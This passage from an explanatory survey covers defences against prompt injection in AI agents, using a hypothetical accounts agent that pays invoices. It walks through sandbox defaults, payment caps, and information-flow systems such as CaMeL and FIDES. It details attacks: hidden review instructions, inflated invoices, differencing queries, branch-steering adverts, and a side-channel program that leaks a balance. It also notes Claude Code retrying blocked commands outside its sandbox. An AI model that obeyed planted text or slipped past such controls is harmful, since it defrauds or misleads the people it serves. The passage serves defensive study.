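The main coding agents now include some of these controls, with different defaults. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, Cursor's *Terminal* as of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code documentation as of October 2026, and an announcement by Zed, another code editor.

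| Agent | Sandbox for commands | Default network access for commands | Default limit on writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | None | Workspace only, with some configuration folders protected |
| Cursor | On | None, or a built-in list of sites | Workspace and temporary folders, with Cursor's configuration protected |
| Zed | On | None | Project folders only, with version-control settings protected |
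| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | No sandbox limit | No sandbox limit |

The entry for Cursor's network access has two values because *Terminal* describes the network as blocked by default but also describes a default mode that allows common package registries and cloud providers.

These products also behave differently when the sandbox is unavailable. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox cannot start. On a Linux system too old for Cursor's sandbox, Cursor asks the user before it runs each command, which is closer to a fail-safe default. Claude Code may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person or a second model reviews the retry, or it runs without review. An administrator can turn retries off.

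Vendors have a commercial reason to improve these defaults. NVIDIA and Haugland observe that users who must approve every command soon stop reading the approval prompts. Haugland reports that Cursor's agents stop to ask 40% less often in a sandbox, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in a sandbox in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes stricter settings for its own staff, who cannot turn off the sandbox requirement and need approval before Codex connects to an unfamiliar site.

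The built-in sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't cover tools that connect to outside services. Email and payment tools normally do, so the accounts firm has to set its limits in the mail and payment software.

### A ceiling on the loss

The payment limits give the firm a figure that does not depend on the model at all. If the software allows at most n payments a day of at most c dollars each, and nobody notices the fraud for d days, then

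payment loss ≤ n × c × d.

With d = 1, this is the accounts agent's blast radius of $20,000. The formula contains no attack success rate, so the ceiling doesn't depend on how easily emails can mislead the model. It also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The ceiling on losses depends on how often the firm reconciles its books as much as on the size of each payment. If the firm does this only once a month, after 22 working days, the ceiling rises to $440,000. A separate monthly limit of, say, $70,000 would lower it, provided the firm's real bills fit within that limit.

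The ceiling holds only if the payment software keeps its own count and the agent cannot change the count, the limits or the approved list. The agent must also have no other way to move money. The limit must apply to all copies of the agent together, since three copies with separate limits could lose $60,000 a day.

With these controls in place, the five attacks on the accounts agent come out as follows.

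| Attack | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files | No command tool, or a sandbox that limits writing; backups out of the agent's reach | Stopped, except for files in the workspace, which the firm can restore |
| Send out the ledger | Email only to the manager; no other outgoing connections | Stopped, except for the few bytes a day that payment amounts can carry |
| Substitute an account | Payment software fixes each supplier's account number | Stopped |
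| Inflate an invoice | Limits per payment and per day | Capped at $2,000 an invoice and $20,000 a day |
| Slant the report | None | Neither stopped nor capped |

### Manipulated output

NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance does not cover the inflated invoice or the slanted report. A note in it treats risks from inaccurate or "adversarially manipulated output" as the user's responsibility. That is reasonable for a coding agent, because a programmer can read its code before anyone relies on it. It works much less well for the accounts agent, whose output is a payment that takes effect without anyone reviewing it.

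AWS's principles call for a person to decide on each financial transaction at first. They allow the agent more autonomy only when records show that its recommendations for that kind of operation have been sound. AWS also warns that people who must approve too many requests start approving them by reflex.

Defenders of containment answer more broadly that a firm does not need to prevent every loss if it knows the largest one it can suffer. NVIDIA tells organisations to fit its controls to their own tolerance for risk, and AWS would permanently keep some limits on actions whose consequences a reasonable risk analysis finds unacceptable. The firm can treat other losses as ordinary business losses. An insurer can price a policy against a known maximum. An overcharge by an approved supplier is often reversible, because the firm knows who has the money and can deduct $800 from the next bill. The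 firm may also accept the loss, as it does when it lets a junior employee make small purchases without a second signature. If the agent saves $36,000 a year in clerical work and two inflated invoices cost $1,600, the firm is still well ahead.

This answer is convincing for payments if the firm finds its losses. A firm that never compares invoices with orders won't notice that it paid $800 too much, so it can't recover the money or claim on its insurance. Insurers could also face claims from many policyholders in the same week if one message deceives a widely used model.

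It does not work for the slanted report, because there is no maximum loss to insure or accept. If the manager gives the worse supplier a $400,000 contract, the agent has made no improper payment, and the size of the loss depends on the manager's decision, which the agent's limits do not restrict.

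## The case that harm can be done entirely within permission

With every recommended limit in place, a deceived accounts agent can still pay $800 too much or steer the manager to the wrong supplier. Some researchers conclude that tighter limits would not prevent this, because the rules have to permit the harmful action.

1. An access check decides by who is acting, on what, and how.
2. A useful agent must have permission for some actions with serious consequences.
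3. Whether such an action is right on a given occasion depends on reasons that the check does not use.

An attacker who controls the agent's reasons can therefore cause harm without breaking a rule. This is consistent with everything containment achieves, because it means only that some harm remains. How much remains depends on how well the premises hold.

### Testing the premises

Access checks can use more facts than the "who, what and how" in the premise. The firm's payment software already counts the day's payments, and it could also look up the price on the buyer's order. When the software looks up a fact itself, it doesn't have to rely on what a supplier told the agent. But someone has to choose those facts in advance, and an attacker can exploit any that they leave out.

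Many checks leave out what the agent did earlier. Wang, Wang and colleagues show the consequence in *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about a company's databases. In their example, a policy permits tax totals but protects individual records. A user asks for the total over all regions, then for the total over all regions except North, where there is only one taxpayer. The policy permits both queries, and

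total for all regions − total for all regions except North = tax paid by the one taxpayer in North.

A rule against totals over small groups would not block this attack if both totals cover many people. Wang and colleagues tried 25 versions of the attack on each of six systems. It succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on four open-source systems, 12% on Google's BigQuery agent, and none on Databricks' agent. When the attacker stated only a goal and left the agent to devise the queries, the attack succeeded once in 25 attempts on the Databricks agent.

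The dishonest party in this example is the agent's user, so nobody deceives the agent. A check that tracked what the agent had already disclosed, as Wang and colleagues recommend, could prevent the leak without assessing anyone's reasons. Checking each step separately can also miss harm that builds up without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned an ambiguous request for a security inspection into a system outage through steps that each seemed justified.

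Siu, He and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Position* for the premise that useful agents need risky permissions. One of them reviewed all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two tests of whether agents obey instructions planted in what they read, and for each task found an ordinary situation in which a user might want the same action. For example, moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 could be theft, or it could be a down payment by someone with a daily transfer limit.

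This shows that the action alone does not reveal an attack, but it proves less about any particular firm. A situation that is plausible elsewhere may never arise in an accounts department, which has no reason to email anyone's passport number to a stranger. The accounts agent's job is narrow enough that the firm can forbid three of the five attacks. For this agent, the premise depends only on its permission to pay suppliers and to report to the manager.

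Having a person make the payments would not avoid the premise if that person relied on the agent's account of each invoice.

Siu and colleagues also defend the premise about reasons, arguing that least privilege restricts what an agent can do but does not verify that an action suits the current task. They would check at every step who gave the command, whether the overall task is authorised, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. They think the concepts of classical security are sound but that developers have applied them to agents incompletely.

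Their checks would catch an emailed command to send out the ledger, because the sender has no authority to give it. The inflated invoice is harder to catch because the firm did tell the agent to pay its suppliers, and the covering note gives a reason to pay more but contains no command.

### Four integrity properties

Qu and colleagues treat an agent's reasoning as needing its own protection. They compare an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the program it produces does what the source code prescribes. By analogy, an agent is secure if its actions match what the user intended. They divide an agent's work into three stages (reasoning, constructing an action and executing it), look for every way to corrupt each stage, and arrive at four properties.

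| Property | What it requires | How the accounts agent could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | It obeys a line in an email that tells it to send out the ledger |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only where its origin permits | It copies one supplier's prices into a message to another |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant manipulative content does not change a decision | It rates a supplier higher because the supplier's emails praise the supplier |
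| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | An add-on that reads invoices also copies the firm's passwords |

They define judgement integrity with an equation. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision, such as a score, a ranking or a yes or no. An attacker adds content δ, which turns the data into d ⊕ δ. The addition is task-irrelevant if it does not change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgement integrity requires that, for every task-irrelevant δ,

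J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

If a supplier's record deserves third place, the supplier must stay in third place however warmly it describes itself.

An agent can satisfy the equation, which requires consistency, and still make bad decisions. For example, an agent that gave every supplier full marks would satisfy it. A model that picks its words partly at random may also give different answers to the same unaltered email, so a realistic test has to compare results over many runs.

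Qu and colleagues assessed eleven defences against the four properties by analysing how each one works. They found that CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent, which constrain an agent's tool calls, do not enforce judgement integrity, although they credit CaMeL with fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity. Such constraints do not stop an agent from writing a biased assessment, because doing so requires no unauthorised call. Filters that detect and remove planted instructions earn partial credit, but these filters have nothing to remove when the manipulative text contains no instruction.

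Keeping outside data away from the model would not solve the problem either, because the agent needs that data to make its decision. It cannot compare suppliers, for example, without reading about them. Qu and colleagues concede that judgement integrity is hard to formalise and that no current system achieves all four properties, but they justify the definition as a target against which to measure defences.

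### How easily added text changes a judgement

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 AI models review and score 898 scientific conference papers, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction to give only a positive review. They altered a font so that a person would see ordinary copyright text where software read the instruction. Among papers a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised 71% to at least 8 with Gemini 3 Flash and 67% with GPT-4o-mini, but under 2% with GPT-5.4. A reviewing agent must have permission to submit scores, and 8 is as valid a score as 4, so no limit on its tools would have exposed the change.

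Results from 2025 vary more. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a hidden instruction aimed at the rating produced a perfect 10 in 30% of cases with GPT-5-mini and nearly 57% with the older GPT-4o-mini. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), a hidden prompt taken from real preprints had no clear effect on GPT-4o, which already gave the two test papers average ratings of 8 and 8.3.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple injections could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time without one. Such a model comes close to satisfying Qu and colleagues' equation because it approves almost everything.

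All these attacks used commands, which developers can train a model to ignore. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a command with plain praise in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models to rank ten résumés for an IT support job, with one sentence added to one résumé. The praise read "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate," and the command told the model to rate the candidate above all others regardless of the résumé's content. When all ten résumés were equally good, the added sentence had these effects.

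| Model | Average places gained from praise | Average places gained from a command |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |

When the résumés were equal, DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to unsupported praise as strongly as to a command. This is an easy test for an attacker, since any small difference can break a tie. In a mixed pool, where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, praise still lifted a less experienced candidate by an average of 3.0 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, and a command by 6.5. Praise had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini in that pool. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and in the pool of equals it nearly vanished once about 80% did.

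*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines résumés from working hiring systems and reports that over 90% of the hidden injections contained only data and no explicit instruction. A filter that searches for instructions would miss these injections.

A seller can gain an advantage without hiding or inventing anything. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an agent chose one of eight products. A second model then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases, measured over 200 trials before and 200 after each rewrite, rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the product-model combinations showed no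 significant change, but one phone case gained 23.6 points.

A product's position on the page also affected which one the agents chose. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the middle columns of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a better guide to what kind of influence to test for than to how strong it is today.

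Wrong judgements can do more damage in security work, where companies use agents to sort automatic warnings of possible intrusions. The agent either closes a warning or passes it to a human analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed warning may get no further review, so closing the wrong one can let an attack continue undetected. The attacker can also easily reach the agent. According to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), systems routinely log an intruder's requests, so any text in them becomes part of the evidence the model must analyse.

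*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that fixed instructions planted in such records failed, but plausible cover stories succeeded. For example, an intruder might label the activity a scheduled security test, and if it were one, the agent would be right to close the warning.

### Corrupted reasoning and corrupted evidence

Qu and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish bad reasoning from sound reasoning based on false evidence. A candidate's self-praise in a résumé gives the employer no new information, so a model that moves the candidate up four places because of it has reasoned badly. But a forged invoice or a false cover story gives even a good reasoner grounds to change its answer, so a model deceived by one may still have reasoned soundly.

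The definition depends on whether an addition changes the answer that "a correct reasoner would produce", which could mean either the best answer the text supports or the answer that is true in the world. On the first reading, a convincing forgery changes the answer, so judgement integrity requires nothing of the agent. On the second, a forged letter doesn't change what the firm owes, so the agent would have to reach the same decision with or without the letter.

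No agent can meet the second demand from the text alone. For example, a supplier might write, "As your buyer agreed by phone, the price is now $1,900." The buyer may have agreed, or the supplier may be lying. The letter is the same in both cases, so d and J(q, d) are also the same, and whatever the agent decides will be wrong in one of them. However well it reasons, the agent needs information from outside the letter, such as a call to the buyer, to tell the cases apart.

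Many real failures combine false evidence with careless reasoning. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent reads in a database note that it should use revenue figures as stored, and in a planted file that it should multiply them by 1.5. The file is false evidence, but a careful reasoner would notice the conflict and ask which source had authority.

A system can enforce permissions strictly and still be easy to mislead. In tests, the Databricks agent allowed only one of 150 attempts to make it act or disclose data without authorisation. But planted documents that contradicted a genuine source misled it in 80% of attempts, and misled BigQuery's agent in 86%. False statements in less prominent database fields misled the Databricks agent only 24% of the time.

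The inflated invoice can corrupt either the accounts agent's reasoning or its evidence, depending on what the agent can read. If the agent has the buyer's order for $1,100 and still pays $1,900 because the covering note sounds reasonable, its reasoning has failed. If it has only the invoice and a note containing a false claim that the buyer agreed, it may have reasoned correctly from false evidence.

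Where an order exists, the same remedy works in both cases. Ordinary software compares the invoice with the order, as in Clark and Wilson's model, so the supplier can no longer argue about the price. The premise that the check doesn't use the relevant reasons is then false for that payment. It remains true when nobody can fix the price in advance, as with a repair billed by the hour, where the supplier's word may be the only evidence of the hours worked.

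A supplier can slant the weekly report from a firm's agent by corrupting the agent's reasoning with empty praise or its evidence with invented delivery figures. The firm can prevent the latter by having the agent take the figures from the warehouse's own records.

Selective truth is harder to classify. A supplier that mentions every early delivery and no late ones has said nothing false, and reasonable managers might disagree about what a balanced report would include. Without an agreed correct answer, the firm cannot tell whether an addition was irrelevant and has nothing to test with Qu and colleagues' equation.

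Baxi and colleagues suggest relying less on free-form self-promotion and looking more closely at candidates near the cut-off. The accounts firm could go further and exclude suppliers' emails from the comparison. The manager's report would then be harder to slant, but it might omit a good explanation for a late delivery.

### The comparison with human clerks

A defender of access control can fairly ask why an agent should meet a higher standard than a human clerk. Clerks also pay padded invoices and warm to suppliers who flatter them. Firms limit what clerks can spend, audit the books and recover money paid by mistake, but they don't require clerks to be immune to persuasion.

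The evidence on shopping agents partly supports the comparison. Allouah and colleagues found that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, and that agents and people both favour products that are near the top of a page or endorsed by the shop. But the models varied so much in how strongly they responded that most must also differ considerably from people.

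Spending limits work as well for an agent as for a clerk, and auditing works better in one respect. An auditor can run the agent again with a supplier's praise deleted and compare the two ratings, which directly tests Qu and colleagues' equation. A clerk given the same test would remember the first version. The test does not expose false evidence, though, and someone still has to decide which sentences count as praise.

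The comparison is weaker at scale. Suppose a supplier sends the same letter to 1,000 customers, overcharging each by $800, and one clerk in twenty pays. The supplier gains about $40,000, and the other 950 clerks have a reason to complain. If all the customers use agents built on one model, the supplier can privately test different wordings on that model and send only one that works. The gain could then approach $800,000, with few complaints to alert anyone.

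That is the worst case, because agents with different instructions and records will not all respond alike. The sentence that moved DeepSeek-V3.2 by four places barely moved GPT-4o-mini. A single letter is much less profitable when firms use different models or check invoices against their own orders.

A good record is also less reassuring for an agent than for a clerk, because the supplier can replace the agent's model overnight. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top between its preview version and its official release. A firm that gives its agent more freedom after months of sound decisions would need to repeat its tests after each model change.

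Whether a harm can be reversed depends more on the kind of harm than on who caused it. A firm can recover an overpayment, but it cannot make a user forget a taxpayer's figure or undo an intrusion that continued after the agent closed the warning. A better supplier that lost a contract because of a slanted report, or a job applicant whom a screening model ranked too low, may never learn the reason and so have little basis for challenging the decision.

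## The case for controlling which data may influence which action

Some researchers think that developers have wrongly applied access control to an agent's actions instead of the data that influences them. Permission to make payments doesn't separate honest payments from fraudulent ones, because the difference lies in where the account number and the amount came from. If software recorded the origin of every value and checked it before each tool call, a malicious email could mislead the model but still not cause it to send money to a new account.

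This approach is both stricter and more flexible than a permission list. A general assistant needs to email people whom nobody listed in advance, so a fixed list of recipients would severely limit it. A rule based on where an address came from can allow any address the user typed and refuse any address taken from an email.

### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between them.

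The controller shows the privileged model only the names of untrusted texts. Suppose a manager requests a summary of the latest supplier email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1` and returns that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`, having directed the whole task without reading anything the supplier wrote.

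Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, such as "invoice" and "complaint", the controller can confirm that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. With this check, an early form of endorsement, an attacker might cause the wrong choice but could not insert instructions.

He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, so an attacker can try to get the user to paste in malicious text.

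The pattern has another weakness, which Willison learned of two years later. The quarantined model still supplies the values that the tools use. If the manager asks the agent to pay "the account on the latest invoice", the privileged model correctly plans one payment. But a hidden line in the invoice can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, and the money then goes to the attacker even though the plan is unchanged.

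### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to close that gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns the user's request into a program and tracks the data that moves through it. If the manager asks the accounts agent to pay Harbour Paper's latest invoice, the program might look like this:

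```
invoice = get_latest_email("Harbour Paper")
amount = query_quarantined_llm("Find the amount due in [invoice]", output_schema=Money)
payee = ledger_lookup("Harbour Paper")
pay(payee, amount)
```

The system works in four steps.

1. The planner, which is the privileged model, sees only the manager's request. It writes the whole program, in a restricted version of Python, before any model reads the invoice.
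2. The quarantined model extracts the amount. It has no tools, and its answer must fit the stated format, here a sum of money.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value inherits the labels of whatever the program computed it from, so `amount` is untrusted because `invoice` is.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

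Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that such a system can have. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. Isolating the planner is enough for control flow integrity, because no email can add a line to a finished program, but data flow security depends on the labels and policies.

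The accounts agent's program above has no call that deletes files or emails the ledger, so no invoice can cause either. A policy that requires `payee` to come from the ledger blocks payment to the substituted account. The firm could already stop these three attacks with fixed limits, so CaMeL adds less here than it would for an assistant with a wide range of tasks.

Willison welcomed CaMeL mainly because it does not rely on recognising attacks. A persistent attacker could find attacks that a detector misses, but a policy based on where data came from applies in the same way however persuasive a malicious email is.

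The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful and requires much more computation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists CaMeL's results on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

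AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, none designed to defeat CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of twelve earlier defences, which relied on models or detectors, were reported to stop almost all attacks in such tests. Attackers who adapted to these defences then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Fixed code is probably harder to defeat than a detector, but Narisetty and colleagues found no comparable independent trial of systems like CaMeL.

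### Leaks around the labels

CaMeL's designers showed that it has side channels, through which a program can reveal a secret without copying it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two. The first depends on a branch the program does not take. The following version reveals whether the firm's balance is above $10,000.

```
tmp = True
rich = True
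if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public, and the interpreter allows the email. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends nothing. The outsider learns whether the balance is high by seeing whether an email arrives. Garby and colleagues trace the trick to a 1974 paper by Fenton.

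The second leak comes from the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failed attempt. The loop runs outside the interpreter, so nothing labels the data that passes through it. If a secret affects whether a policy blocks an attempt, the result can reveal one bit of the secret, and unlimited retries can reveal the rest.

An outsider would struggle to use either leak directly, because the planner writes the program without reading any outside text. But the retry loop returns error messages to the planner, and these may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors them, but without a formal guarantee. The leaks would matter more if the planner pursued a wrong goal, since it could then write a program that uses them without an outsider's influence.

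### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that must finish its program before seeing any data cannot do every job. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Let S(d) be the set of call sequences that solve the task when the data are d. The task is data-independent if these sets have at least one sequence in common:

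⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

Forwarding today's supplier emails to the manager is data-independent, but handling the requests in those emails is data-dependent, because the right next call depends on what each email says.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to handle more of the data-dependent tasks. FIDES calls its planner one step at a time. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would change the label of the planner's context. The planner can then either have a quarantined model extract an answer in a fixed format or open the variable itself. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted, much as in Biba's low-water-mark rule, and the planner loses the use of sensitive tools.

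In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same group, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out two policies that they think cover most practical cases.

- Trusted action: the agent may make the call only if it decided to do so in a trusted context, with trusted values in the arguments that matter.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

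The second policy, permitted flow, uses labels that list authorised readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the ledger, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A call that sends data out of the firm needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. The slanted report satisfies permitted flow because the manager may read everything in it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. It completed on average 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent under the same enforcement. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict policies in such systems can lead to a loss of up to 30% of tasks compared with an agent under no enforcement.

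### Labels on a payment

The accounts agent's main tool call is `pay(payee, amount)`. The payee comes from the ledger and is trusted, which can be written T. The amount comes from the supplier's invoice and is untrusted, or U. Combining a trusted value with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result, so the call as a whole has the label

T ⊔ U = U.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for a tool that sends money:

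AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

"AG" means "at every point of every possible run", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. The rule forbids the agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Every supplier's invoice is an untrusted source, so the accounts agent could never pay one.

The firm has to relax the rule, which it can do in several ways. The table is for an example in which the buyer ordered goods for $1,100.

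| What `pay` requires | Genuine invoice for $1,100 | Thief's account number | Inflated invoice for $1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee and trusted amount | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Trusted payee, any amount up to $2,000 | Paid | Blocked | Paid |
| Trusted payee, amount that a person endorses after reading the invoice | Paid | Blocked | Paid if the covering note convinces the person |
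| Trusted payee, amount from the buyer's order | Paid | Blocked | $1,100 paid |

The second rule is an endorsement because it accepts any figure the supplier writes for a payment below the limit. The inflated invoice exploits this. The labels correctly record that a supplier chose the figure of $1,900, and the policy allows suppliers to do so.

Even a narrow endorsement can let an attacker influence an important decision. Garby and colleagues point out that if the software endorses only a choice among n fixed options, an attacker can convey at most log₂ n bits through it. With eight categories of email, the limit is three bits. This restricts the amount of information but not its importance, since a one-bit choice between two suppliers may decide a $400,000 contract.

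Like Clark and Wilson's check, the fourth rule relies on the buyer's order, so both work only when someone has fixed the price in advance. The invoice still triggers the payment, so a supplier that sends the same invoice twice might be paid twice.

Labels could make it harder to slant the weekly report unnoticed. If a separate call to the quarantined model writes each supplier's paragraph, the software can print that paragraph's sources beside it. The manager would then see that a paragraph praising a supplier is based entirely on that supplier's emails. A single call that compares all the suppliers would lose this advantage, because its output would carry every supplier's label.

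### Asking a person to endorse

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing agents by tasks completed is unfair to systems like FIDES. An ordinary agent in a sensitive job asks a person to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when a tool call breaks a policy. They therefore count how often a person must step in. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed.

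Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planner access to the labels and policies, so it can choose actions that violate fewer policies. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. PRUDENTIA reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. With no interventions allowed, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

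These results measure how often the agent interrupts a person, but not how well the person decides. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed the user would approve each request. An endorsement also covers more than an approval, because once the user endorses an email, the agent may act on anything in it, including a line the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues declined to offer an equivalent shortcut for secrets because the decision to reveal one depends too much on the situation.

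For the accounts agent, this would save the clerk little work. Ten invoices usually arrive in ten emails, so the clerk would have to make ten endorsements instead of approving ten payments. And if the clerk endorses the dishonest supplier's covering note, the same text that would have deceived the agent has deceived the clerk.

### Steering a plan down the wrong branch

Untrusted data can also influence an action by deciding which part of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues found this problem when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally look at the screen before every step, which CaMeL forbids its planner to do.

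The solution was to have the planner write out every contingency in advance. When the plan runs, a quarantined model describes the screen and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the answer determines which branch runs next. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. In a given run, about half of a plan's steps were unused fallbacks.

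The design kept a fair share of the agent's ability. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without isolation, the isolated version completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when it had five attempts at each. Reaching the higher figure in practice requires a way to recognise which attempt worked. The isolated version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version built on FIDES, which consults its planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

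Text on the screen cannot add a step to such a plan, but it can affect which steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already contains an instruction to find and dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. In another, tiny changes to the pixels of a banner mislead the quarantined model about where to click. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each answer, but both attacks could still succeed.

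Their version of CaMeL left out the policies, because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to judge. A call such as `pay` does have one, so labels help more there. Suppose the manager's request leads to this plan:

```
if query_quarantined_llm("Have the goods in [invoice] arrived?", output_schema=Bool):
    pay(payee, amount)
else:
    ask_buyer(invoice)
```

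Suppose a supplier that has delivered nothing writes that the goods arrived on Tuesday. CaMeL can give the payment the same label as the claim that led to it, and a strict policy would then block the payment. But the policy would also block payment for every genuine delivery unless the firm endorsed the supplier's claim. Using the warehouse's records to determine whether the goods arrived would avoid this problem.

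Branch steering is still less dangerous than free control of the agent, because the attacker can make the agent take only steps that the planner wrote. Foerster and colleagues also expect attacks on a specific task, such as a funds transfer, to require several coordinated deceptions.

### Attacks that several systems fail to stop

If the remaining attacks came from programming errors, a system with proven label tracking would eliminate them. To test this, Garby and colleagues built the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, including the conversation with the model. They give a computer-checked proof that their interpreter satisfies noninterference. Roughly, this means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted parts of their results have the same probabilities. The untrusted inputs may still affect whether a run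 finishes.

A program can suspend this guarantee for integrity only with an explicit `endorse` command, which a reviewer can search for. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot be used to leak secrets.

They used the language to write an agent called RANDORI. Its planner practises on an artificial version of the world, where retries are harmless, and then runs the finished plan on the real one. The planner may include endorsements in the plan, but only before it has seen any real data.

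Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to the accounts agent's work. They paired each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran every combination three times with each of three models. The table compares RANDORI with their own runs of CaMeL, both using the model MiMo-v2.5.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
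| RANDORI | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed, a much larger loss than the seven points in Narisetty and colleagues' results for the whole benchmark. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise comparisons, and the margins of error for these systems overlap. But the direction of the difference is consistent with the payment example, because many banking tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data.

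Most of the attacks did not test the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task, so isolating the planner was generally enough. One exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could again control which tools the agent called, and the attack succeeded when no policies were in place.

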